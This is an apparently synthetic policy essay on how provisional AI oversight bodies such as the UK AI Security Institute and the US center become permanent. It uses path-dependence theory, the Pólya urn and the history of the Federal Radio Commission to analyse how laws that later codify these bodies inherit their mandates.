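# Path dependence when provisional AI oversight bodies become permanent institutions

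## Provisional bodies in AI oversight and their legal footing

Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to test the most capable AI systems and advise on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, Japan and the European Union followed early in 2024, and South Korea opened one at the end of that year. Ministers and senior officials created these bodies by executive decision because the technology was moving quickly and a statute often takes years, while an announcement takes days. South Korea and the European Union have since written theirs into legislation. The United Kingdom and the United States have not yet settled whether to do the same.

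The hurried beginnings of these bodies may matter later because of path dependence, in which early choices shape the outcome by making it harder to change course. An interim office acquires a mandate, a host ministry, a staff, testing methods and working relations with the companies whose products it tests. A later law may keep all of this or start afresh. Few AI bodies first set up by executive decision have yet been given a basis in statute, so much of the evidence on long-run effects comes from older agencies, including those that governments set up for radio, genetic engineering, embryology and nuclear power.

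### Three senses of "permanent"

A provisional body is an office that a government creates by executive or ministerial decision, with no statute of its own, and that the same authority can rename, move or close. A body has statutory footing when legislation establishes its existence, duties or powers, so that only legislation can remove them. A provisional body gains this footing through codification, when a legislature writes the existing office and its functions into a statute. People call a body "permanent" at three points in this process, and a different authority can close it at each point.

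The weakest sense of permanence is survival in practice. The office outlasts the event that prompted it, hires people, publishes, and becomes something other officials rely on, but its legal position does not change. The minister or head of government who set it up, or a successor, can still close it without asking the legislature. Britain's AI Security Institute shows how much freedom ministers have. It began in April 2023 as a taskforce, and ministers have since renamed it three times. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the science department that housed it. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced in a single sentence that responsibility for the institute, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector, would move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The government could presumably close the institute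 just as easily. Still, the Prime Minister kept the institute when dissolving its department, which is some evidence of permanence in practice.

A regular budget line makes a body permanent in a stronger sense, because the state's ordinary budget funds it every year in place of start-up money. The executive can still close the office, and the legislature can now also end it by refusing the money. How much a budget line protects a body depends on how finely the legislature divides the budget. The British Parliament votes money to departments in large blocks, and ministers have considerable room to move funds between units within a block. The US Congress often sets an amount for a particular programme, and the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a president's freedom to leave that money unspent.

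A minister who wants to abolish a statutory body has to ask the legislature to repeal the law behind it. This is a real barrier but a limited one, because ministers can leave the body's posts empty and legislatures can stop funding it. Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment by an act of 1972, withdrew its funding in 1995 and never repealed the act. A law may also provide only partial footing, for example by giving a body duties while leaving the executive to decide its form, or by recognising the body without giving it power over companies. It therefore helps to ask whether the law covers an AI body's existence, duties or powers.

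Bodies do not always go through these steps in order. South Korea's institute was provided for in an act in force little more than a year after it opened, before it had much of a record to justify keeping it.

### Five bodies compared

The table shows the founding and present position of the UK institute, the US center, the EU AI Office, and the Japanese and Korean institutes. The US center opened as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

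| Body | Founding date | Founding instrument | Host | Legal basis, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | April 2023 as a taskforce, November 2023 as an institute | Ministerial decision, set out in a policy paper to Parliament | Cabinet Office; the science department until July 2026 | No statute of its own |
| US center | November 2023 | Commerce Department announcement | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Commerce | No statute of its own found; a bill was before the House in June 2026 |
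| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Decision of the European Commission | European Commission | Commission decision, with duties under the AI Act |
| Japanese institute | February 2024 | Government decision, under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Information-technology Promotion Agency, Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | No statute of its own known |
| Korean institute | November 2024 | Government decision | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |

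The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted the decision establishing the AI Office in January 2024, when negotiators had reached only a political agreement on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act came into force that August. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a survey of seven such bodies, mistakenly puts the office's launch after the Act's enactment. The office began as a provisional body and was later written into law. The Act sets out the office's duties but defines it as a function of the Commission, which leaves the Commission wide freedom over how to arrange it.

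Two of the hosts in the table, NIST and Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, have their own statutes. These protect the agencies but do little to protect the units inside them. If a Commerce Secretary closed the US center, NIST would remain.

### What a first-wave safety institute does

Araujo and colleagues applied the label "first wave" only to the British, American and Japanese institutes, which took shape around Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They found that all three were part of government, had technical staff, and had a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no general responsibility for AI policy. They excluded the AI Office because it regulates the European market, although it has a safety unit and tests models.

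Testing was the core of the work. In an evaluation, specialists give an AI system tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves. A safety evaluation looks for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, the ability to act for long stretches without human direction, or safeguards that a determined user can get around. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave two reasons for the state to run evaluations. The first was that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, where nobody else could verify the results. The second was that tests bearing on national security require sensitive knowledge that only governments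 hold.

Around the testing Araujo and colleagues placed three functions:

- Research meant mostly practical, empirical work. The UK institute, for instance, studied safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.
- Standards meant guidelines and common procedures. The US center drafted guidance on how developers should manage the risk that others misuse their models, including how to set risk thresholds and how to guard against theft of the model.
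- Cooperation covered agreements between institutes, an international network of them, and support for joint scientific reports.

The British founding paper had a slightly different list: evaluations, foundational research and information exchange. It had no heading for standards, which were more prominent in the United States, where the host was a standards agency.

The three institutes shared a label but differed in practice. By October 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, only the British institute had published substantial work on actual evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans and had probably begun testing. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and it expected to adopt its partners' methods. So even the first wave had no single model for a later law to copy.

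None of the three could make a company do anything. According to the British founding paper, the institute "is not a regulator", its evaluations would not certify any system as safe, and it would hold no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. The paper was a command paper, which a minister presents to Parliament for information, and it made no law. It also left room for change, since the institute would "initially" perform its three functions and would adjust its activities within its mission. The American arrangement was similar and remains so. NIST's current description of the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still refers to voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards for industry.

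Araujo and colleagues argued that the institutes gained from being small, expert and free of regulatory procedures, and that starting without enforcement powers kept them out of political fights over an economically important industry. They also thought that government status gave the institutes some leverage, since companies that refused to cooperate voluntarily might expect stricter rules later. This last argument is plausible, but the threat of legislation weakens the longer nobody carries it out. Araujo and colleagues also noted that critics worried about the institutes' impartiality because they worked so closely with industry.

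*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The institute had no legal power to demand access in the meantime, and only legislation could give it that power.

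### The position in December 2026

The British and American bodies have both survived in practice, through changes of name and, in the British case, of host. The UK institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 30 November. The US center has asked for public comment by 22 February 2027 on draft NIST guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives its user.

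Neither the British institute nor the American center appears to have a statutory basis. The evidence is strong for Britain. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the country has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and that the institute is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. The evidence for the United States is more indirect. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in late June that a committee had just approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the center into law. A bill at that stage still needs to pass both chambers of Congress and normally needs the president's signature. NIST's description of the center under its autumn name cites no act.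 Congress often passes small measures inside large bills, so the American position could change at short notice.

British ministers have left open the possibility of giving the UK institute a legal foundation but have not yet done so. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave in October as minister for AI, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He cited the factory inspectorate of four people that Britain created in 1833 because the state had nobody to enforce the laws Parliament had passed to protect child workers. The UK institute, by contrast, has the experts but is still waiting for the law. The measures that the Cabinet Office announced the same day in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) included possible changes to a bill on cyber security and ways of reporting AI incidents and near misses. They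 would strengthen protections around the institute's work but would not give the institute itself a legal foundation.

The Commons committee listed ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of any power to restrict or halt a release. It also wanted to protect voluntary cooperation and access to talent, which it said had made the institute's work possible so far. These aims may conflict. A company that must hand over a model under a legal order may be less willing to volunteer anything more, and a researcher who joined to do research may not want a regulator's caseload.

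Any British law would therefore have to deal with an existing organisation. Narayan put its technical staff at over a hundred. It sits in the Cabinet Office and usually works with the companies by agreement. Its free testing software, Inspect, is already in use at several other national institutes, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A bill could put each of these arrangements into law as it stands, change it, or leave it out and let it continue. Congress would face much the same choice with the US center, and the European and Korean legislatures have already faced it. The question is which early choices a later law will inherit and which it can still drop.

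## Path dependence: how early choices become costly to reverse

A legislature may keep something that an interim body began because it works well, because nobody proposed an alternative, or because replacing it has become too costly. Only the last is path dependence in the strict sense. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) objected that many writers used the term to mean little more than that earlier events affect later ones. He reserved it for processes in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely, because the cost of switching to a once plausible alternative keeps rising. An investigator can look for evidence of these rising costs. Lock-in may follow, where an early choice persists because changing it costs too much, even if people would now prefer something else.

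### Increasing returns

Economists developed the theory of path dependence to explain why some technologies win. Under increasing returns, an option becomes more valuable to each new user as more people choose it. David's example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter largely to stop its type bars from jamming, and Remington began manufacturing it in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some rival designs had no type bars to jam and had a more sensible keyboard, yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

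In David's explanation, typewriters and typists formed a system. An office gained from buying the layout that most typists knew, and a typist gained from learning the layout that most offices owned, so the cost of using QWERTY fell as more people adopted it. Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the start. Retraining was expensive for typists, while manufacturers could fit different keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. Something similar may happen between an interim body and the law that follows it. Drafters can change a clause easily, but an office with trained staff and settled habits is much harder to change, so the drafters are likely to fit the bill around the office.

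Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, turned the idea into a model. People choose one after another between two technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives two numerical versions. In the simpler one, half the people initially value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half have the opposite preference. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even people who initially preferred B choose A, so everyone adopts A from then on. Which technology gains that lead depends on the order in which people happen to choose.

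In the other version, everybody has the same preferences and the group still ends up worse off. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 with every ten. The first person picks A, and so does each person after that, because B still has no users and is still worth 4. Each choice is reasonable given the information that person has. But after 90 adoptions A is worth 19, while B would have been worth 31 with the same number of adoptions.

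Arthur concluded that an economy can become locked in to a path that may not be efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily change. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he compared this to an island where drivers can choose which side of the road to use. Once nearly everyone drives on the left, a small reward for driving on the right will not persuade anyone to switch.

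Of the cases in Puffert's article, nuclear power most closely resembles a government acting in a hurry. Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that the light-water reactor, which engineers had adapted from submarines, went into civilian use during the Cold War because a quick demonstration of peaceful nuclear technology had more political value than a search for the best design. Engineers then gained experience with light-water reactors, which made the design the rational choice for the next plant even after the political reason had gone. Cowan thought that other designs might have proved superior with the same amount of development.

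### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn, a simple game with coloured balls, shows how a process of this kind can turn early accidents into lasting differences. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles near some value, and at the outset every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

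Suppose that the first draws all come up red. The chances then change as follows.

| Red draws so far (no blue) | Balls in the urn | Chance that the next draw is red | Chance that red ends in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 red, 1 blue | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 red, 1 blue | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3 red, 1 blue | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| 3 | 4 red, 1 blue | 4/5 | 15/16 |

The last column can be calculated because the urn behaves as if its final red share *x* had been picked at random at the start, with all values equally likely, and each draw then came up red with probability *x*. An opening run of *k* reds has probability *x*^*k*, so such a run makes high values of *x* more likely. The probability density of *x* becomes (*k* + 1)*x*^*k*, and the probability that *x* exceeds one half is 1 − (1/2)^(*k*+1). This gives 3/4 after one red draw and 15/16 after three. The chance of starting with three reds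 is a quarter (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), compared with an eighth for three heads from a fair coin.

The same event has much less effect later. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, one more red draw raises the chance of a red majority only from 50 to about 54 per cent. Even after three reds at the start, blue ends in the majority in one urn out of sixteen.

*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) showed that social scientists often read too much into this game. The urn can settle at any ratio, for example 63 to 37, so an early lead need not drive out the other colour. That requires stronger feedback, as in the generalised urn that David borrowed from Arthur and his co-authors. Page also pointed out that the odds of the next draw depend only on the number of balls of each colour, whatever the order of the earlier draws. Someone who knows exactly what an institution has accumulated might therefore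 not need its whole history to judge how hard it would be to change.

Page proved that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to decide the long-run result. In one of his urn models, both colours reinforce themselves, but one does so much more strongly and always wins in the end. Likewise, both kinds of oversight body might become more entrenched with use, and one might still prevail wherever a country began. Conversely, a limit on money or time can make history matter without increasing returns, because choosing one option uses up what another would have needed. For example, a government that uses its only AI bill of a session to codify an existing institute may have no parliamentary time left to create a different kind of regulator.

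The main thing the urn model leaves out is outside shocks, which matter most for young institutions. In the urn with four red balls and one blue, red has a 15/16 chance of a majority, but adding ten blue balls cuts that chance to below 3 per cent. In an urn with 400 red and 100 blue, the same ten balls would make almost no difference. A three-year-old AI institute is closer to the small urn, so a serious accident, an election or a sudden jump in what models can do could outweigh everything it has accumulated. The model also leaves out people's aims and foresight, and a minister's power to abolish the institute.

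Shocks can also prevent any settled path from forming. Bernhard, in *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence*, found that some turning points lead to a rapid succession of regimes instead of lock-in, and he counted external shocks among the causes. He studied whole political regimes, so the comparison with a small office is loose. Still, the US center has had three names in three years, and it would be rash to assume that every interim body is already on a settled path.

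### Why politics may be more prone to lock-in

Arthur listed four conditions that produce increasing returns. Pierson, building on the economic historian Douglass North, argued that all four are common in political institutions. They apply readily to an AI institute:

- *Set-up costs.* Founding an office takes money and effort, and a replacement has to pay for much of this again. Economists normally tell people to ignore money already spent. Pierson's answer was that earlier investments still yield benefits today, which a new arrangement could match only after large new investments.
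- *Learning.* Staff become better at the tests they run, and companies learn what the office will ask them for.
- *Coordination.* An arrangement gains value when others use it too. If several national institutes run the British testing software, any one of them loses something by leaving it.
- *Expectations.* People back the option they expect to last. A developer that expects ministers to keep an institute has more reason to invest in working with it, and this makes the institute easier to keep.

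Pierson then argued that these effects should be stronger in politics than in markets. A dissatisfied customer can go to another firm, but a citizen or company cannot easily leave the jurisdiction of a public body. People who hold authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, turning a small advantage into a large one. Politics also has no equivalent of prices to show when an institution is performing badly, and it is often hard to tell which part of the institution is responsible.

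Politicians' short time horizons also make reform harder. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the American state pension. Stockman saw no point in using political capital on a problem that someone else would face in 2010. In most reforms, the politician who orders the change likewise bears the burden now, while a successor gets the benefit.

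Pierson's last reason is that lawmakers design institutions to resist change. The political scientist Terry Moe had observed that an agency's founders expect their opponents to win power one day, so they may create structures that even the founders cannot control. This argument fits a codified body much better than a provisional one, which remains easy to abolish legally even as its staff, methods and company contacts become hard to replace.

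Pierson cited Theda Skocpol's work on American voluntary associations with very large memberships. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 had enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (0.5 per cent for single-sex groups) for at least five decades. That persistence does not show that rising switching costs kept members from leaving. Pierson also conceded that governments can sometimes force a jump to another path, as Britain did with metric units, and a temporary law might do the same on a smaller scale. He thought such jumps were easiest when the main problem was getting everybody to switch at once and switching costs were otherwise low.

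### Sequences that reverse direction

An early choice can have lasting effects without reinforcing itself. The sociologist James Mahoney's *Path dependence in historical sociology* (2000) distinguishes self-reinforcing sequences from reactive ones. In a self-reinforcing sequence, an institutional pattern forms and then reproduces itself over a long period, as with the keyboard. In a reactive sequence, each event causes the next, and the chain may lead far from its starting point. The 17-day interruption in the UK institute's access to new models could begin such a chain. If Parliament responded by giving the institute a legal right of access, the voluntary arrangement would have shaped the law by provoking its own replacement. Pierson recognised such cases but left them outside his definition of path dependence, because the early step does not make further steps in the same direction more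 likely.

Mahoney also required more than a past cause. According to Understanding Society's *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), a blog post that quotes his main definitions, he required an early stage to which the outcome is highly sensitive, early events that prior conditions cannot explain, and strong inertia afterwards. The second requirement is hard to meet. Ministers set up AI institutes for identifiable reasons, so a strict reader could say that nothing about them was contingent. For public bodies, it seems more sensible to ask whether other arrangements were seriously available, even if ministers had reasons for their choice.

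### Imprinting

Sociologists of organisations explain the persistence of founding features differently. In a 1965 essay, *Social Structure and Organizations*, Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organisations of one type tend to date from the same historical period and to keep that period's structure long afterwards. He suggested that the original form might still be the most efficient, that tradition and vested interests might protect it, or that no competitor might be able to force a change. In 2013, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed later research on this effect, known as imprinting. In their definition, an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a short sensitive period and keeps them after the surroundings change.

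Imprinting can persist even if change does not become harder over time. An institute whose founders came from AI companies and universities may go on hiring people like them because its recruiters consider this normal. A government can overcome switching costs with enough money and effort, but it may fail to remove an imprint even when change would be easy, because nobody inside the organisation sees anything to change. Marquis and Tilcsik also thought that an organisation can have more than one sensitive period, for instance during a major transition. Codification could be such a period, in which case the circumstances in which a legislature passes the law might shape the organisation as much as those in which a minister first opened the office.

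### Four kinds of gradual change

Both lock-in and imprinting can give the impression that institutions stand still between crises. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, argued that they often change slowly and in ways that add up to a great deal, and they used the House of Lords as an example. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen had described five kinds of gradual change in 2005, including exhaustion, in which an institution slowly breaks down. Mahoney and Thelen worked with the other four:

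- *Layering* adds new rules beside old ones. Parliament could give the UK institute a power to demand access to models and leave its voluntary agreements in place.
- *Conversion* redirects existing rules to new ends. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they may have begun a conversion, depending on how much its work changed.
- *Drift* leaves the rules unchanged while circumstances change. An institute that tests models before their public release would drift if companies came to use their strongest models internally for long periods without releasing them.
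- *Displacement* replaces the rules, for example by creating a new regulator in place of the institute.

Mahoney and Thelen expected the kind of change to depend on how easily opponents can veto a change in the rules and how much freedom officials have in interpreting them. They expected conversion where vetoes are weak and officials have wide discretion. A provisional body fits this description, since one minister can redirect it and its remit is usually broad. Strong vetoes make layering or drift more likely, with drift where officials also have wide discretion. A statute strengthens the vetoes, so a body that ministers redirected before codification may afterwards change through additions to its law. It may also keep an outdated remit because nobody can assemble a majority to amend it. A body's name or statute can survive all these kinds of change, so that survival alone does not show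 that the body is bound by its past.

### The objection that persistence is often efficient

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have been the most persistent critics of the theory. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they reported finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak, the keyboard that David had considered better. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gains from Dvorak paid for retraining within ten days. Puffert accepts that these experiments were dubious. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis preferred put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Donald Norman, a specialist in ergonomics, put it at about 10 per cent, still much less than the early claims. The critics seem to have won the argument over whether switching today would pay.

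Liebowitz and Margolis went further in 1995 and asked which kinds of path dependence are a problem. Sometimes an early choice persists but is no worse than the alternatives. Sometimes it turns out worse, but nobody could have known this at the time, or changing it now would cost more than the change is worth. They regarded an outcome as truly inefficient only if people could foresee a better one and reach it at an acceptable cost, and they thought such cases very rare. Their reasoning applies to Arthur's second set of numbers. If technology B will be worth 31 and A only 19, the owner of B can sell it below cost to the first users and recover the loss later.

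Experiments give the critics some further support. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether participants in laboratory markets would stay with an inferior product. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they found no case of this and concluded that the danger existed more in theory than in real markets. *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, separated the modest claim that the past influences the future, which hardly anyone disputes, from the dramatic claim that it locks people in to choices that no longer suit them. This distinction is fair, and writers on institutions often establish the modest claim and then assume the dramatic one.

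Puffert's main reply is that the well-known cases involve imperfect foresight. Railway engineers in the 1830s could not know how networks would grow, so the result still depended on history even if nobody made an obvious mistake. He also describes a case where the critics' confidence looks misplaced. British railways used small, outdated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. By Peter Scott's estimate, replacing them would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent. But collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulation obliged the railways to carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. Change followed quickly once the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War. Liebowitz and Margolis could still ask whether nationalisation was worth its cost, which Scott did not address.

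Regulators gave the wagon owners their rights for good reasons, but those rights later became the main obstacle to change. A law that codifies an interim oversight arrangement can create the same problem if it grants companies or agencies entitlements that a later government must buy out.

Pierson's reply concerns politics. The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe needs an owner who can profit from the better option, and nobody owns a better regulator. This weakens their objection but doesn't remove it, because legislators can look ahead to some extent, and keeping an office with experienced staff may simply be good judgement. Anyone who claims that an interim body has bound its successor has to rule out that the successor kept a feature because it was the best one available.

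### Earlier work on AI institutions

Stix (2021) applied these ideas to AI governance in *Foundations for the Future*, before any of the present AI institutes existed. She argued that the first institutions would be critical path dependencies, because governments would see and respond to later technology through them and because established institutions are difficult to change. Deciding not to create an institution could also have lasting effects. She recommended that designers carefully consider an institution's purpose, geographical membership and capacity, meaning its staff and infrastructure.

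She observes that governments facing unexpected change often reach for existing institutions and legal texts because adapting them is quicker than starting again, which suggests how an interim office might shape a law. On this view, a crisis would favour the existing office, the opposite of the shock's effect in the urn. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people blame the office for the crisis.

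Her claims about lock-in are best read as predictions, because she had hardly any AI cases to examine in 2021 and relied on general research into institutions. She also thought that creating a purpose-built institution might be quicker and cheaper than reforming an old one, and that a European AI agency was likely within ten years. The European Union has so far placed its AI Office inside the Commission, so at least one legislature preferred to build on an existing organisation.

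### A four-question test

The theory and its critics together suggest four questions to ask of any feature that passed from an interim body to its successor.

1. *Were there real alternatives at the start?* There should be evidence that somebody with influence considered another host, mandate or method. If only one arrangement was feasible, the early choice decided nothing.
2. *Did the early choice raise the cost of switching?* The evidence might be money, retraining, lost cooperation or the need for many parties to move together. If the cost stayed low, an imprint or plain inattention may explain the persistence better.
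3. *Did the later body keep it?* This means comparing what the body does, as well as what its statute provides, since conversion and drift can change the work under an unchanged text. A feature that provoked its own replacement belongs to a reactive sequence.
4. *Could a common cause explain why it was kept?* The founders and the later legislators may have faced the same problem, taken the same advice or answered to the same interests, and chosen the same solution twice.

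Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, shows how the test works. Puffert reports that George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the mining tramway where he had gained his experience. There was a real alternative, because his rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed 5 feet 6 inches. New lines then had to match their neighbours, and conversion became steadily more expensive; one estimate for converting Spain's different gauge was $5 billion. Stephenson's gauge now covers over half the world's railways. Engineering merit is unlikely to explain this, because many engineers would choose a broader gauge today. The best evidence for path dependence is that regions that began with other gauges have often kept them too.

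That comparison between places with different starting points lets us answer the last question, but it is hard to repeat for AI because there are few institutes and they copy one another. When the Japanese institute adopts its partners' methods, the resulting similarity is not evidence that each found the best solution independently. Older agencies supply more cases, but legislatures choose which interim bodies to write into law and tend to pass over those that disappointed them. A list of codified bodies will therefore show more continuity than interim bodies have in general, so we also need to know how often governments close or rebuild their agencies.

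## Mandates: what later laws copy from the interim body

A mandate sets out a body's purpose and powers. It is the easiest feature of an interim body for a legislature to copy, because drafters can reuse its wording in a bill. It should also be the easiest to change. The AI bills of 2026 show how much drafters copy at the start, but only an older case can show what happens to that wording later.

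### The Federal Radio Commission

The first American broadcasting regulator began as a temporary body. Under the Radio Act of 1912, the Secretary of Commerce licensed radio stations. In April 1926 a federal court ruled, in a case against Zenith, that he could not hold a station to a particular frequency or to particular hours. Some stations then moved to better frequencies or raised their power, and about 200 new ones came on air, so listeners in many places heard several at once. The House of Representatives wanted to strengthen the Secretary's powers, while the Senate preferred a permanent commission. Their compromise, the Radio Act of February 1927, created a Federal Radio Commission of five members to license stations for one year. After that, the Secretary would take over most licensing and the commission would mainly hear appeals.

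This handover never took place. Sorting out the frequencies took longer than a year, so Congress renewed the commission's powers in 1928 and again in early 1929, and in December 1929 it removed the time limit. The Communications Act of 1934 abolished the commission and passed its work to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which still regulates American broadcasting.

The Communications Act of 1934 kept much of the text of the Radio Act of 1927. Congress had told the Federal Radio Commission to act as "public convenience, interest, or necessity" required, a test adapted from railway and utility law, and it gave the FCC the same test in nearly the same provisions. The new act copied, almost word for word, the powers to classify stations, assign frequencies and limit power and hours. The wording also barely changed for the ban on censorship by the regulator and for the rule that a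 station which lets one election candidate use it must offer the others equal opportunities. Section 604 kept every existing licence, order and regulation in force until the FCC changed it. Two of the old commissioners, Eugene Sykes and Thad Brown, joined the FCC, and Sykes became its first chairman.

The commission's plan for the airwaves lasted too. In 1928 it divided the broadcast band into clear channels, on which one powerful station could reach distant listeners at night, and regional and local channels, which weaker stations shared. These three classes survived when a North American agreement moved most stations to new frequencies in 1941. Stations could evidently accept new frequencies when they all moved together, but the classes were harder to change because the large stations and networks had built their businesses on them.

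The main changes in 1934 were to scope and permanence. The FCC also took over interstate telephone and telegraph services, which the Interstate Commerce Commission had regulated. It had seven members instead of five, and its authority had no expiry date.

Congress may have kept the radio commission's early choices because they had become hard to reverse, or simply because it still liked them. It had alternatives. In 1926 an Illinois court had protected a station's established frequency somewhat as if it were property. In May 1934 Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed cancelling all existing licences and reserving a quarter of broadcasting facilities for educational, religious and other non-profit stations, but the Senate rejected the proposal 42 to 23. By then cancellation would have hurt companies that had invested for years under the commission's plan, which is fairly good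 evidence that the cost of switching had risen.

The evidence is weaker for the public-interest test itself. Senator Clarence Dill helped write the 1927 Act and led the 1934 bill through the Senate, so the two laws may be alike because he worked on both. Copying was also partly a way to put off arguments, since President Roosevelt had asked Congress to combine the existing powers first and consider further legislation after the new commission had studied the industry. The Supreme Court made the test's wording harder to replace by interpreting it in a 1933 case about the radio commission and relying on that interpretation in 1943, when it upheld the FCC's rules for networks.

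The radio commission was temporary but not provisional. Congress had written its mandate into law from the start, so the lawmakers of 1934 were copying an earlier law. Lawmakers who codify the UK institute or the US center have only policy papers and press announcements to copy, and governments have rewritten those several times.

### The UK institute: from frontier safety to security

In April 2023, British ministers announced a taskforce to build the country's capability in general-purpose AI models and to make such models safe. Its mandate first narrowed that November, when it became the AI Safety Institute. The founding paper by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute only the safety work. The department kept responsibility for finding public-sector uses of AI and strengthening the country's AI capabilities.

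The institute's stated mission was to make it less likely that sudden progress in AI would catch Britain, or the rest of the world, unprepared. Its evaluations had four priorities: capabilities that could have both harmful and civilian uses, effects on society, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of human control. When Rishi Sunak's government announced the institute, it promised that the institute would look at all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

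The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, as the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* confirms. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change.

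Observers disagreed about the direction of the change. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the government turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, and pointed to the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes the mandate after the renaming as broader, covering both safety and security. AI Now's reading fits the announcement better, because the mandate included bias in 2023 but no longer did in 2025. The AI Safety Institute had reported biased outputs among its early findings in February 2024, so ministers closed off work that had already begun.

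Most of the institute's other work continued. It kept testing models for dangerous knowledge, cyber skills and weak safeguards, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Loss of control, the priority that sounds least like ordinary security work, has grown in importance. The Prime Minister's public warnings in November 2026 centred on it and drew on his conversations with the institute.

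In the theory of gradual institutional change, this was a modest conversion. Ministers removed one subject, added crime, and gave the remaining work a new justification. They could widen the mandate just as easily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help private British firms become trusted testers of AI systems, and they note that this would go beyond its current remit as a security research body. The change would apparently not need a law, but they think it would take a conscious political decision.

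### The US center: two renamings

The American mandate changed more on paper. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute was to help write standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide places to test systems. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute kept operating.

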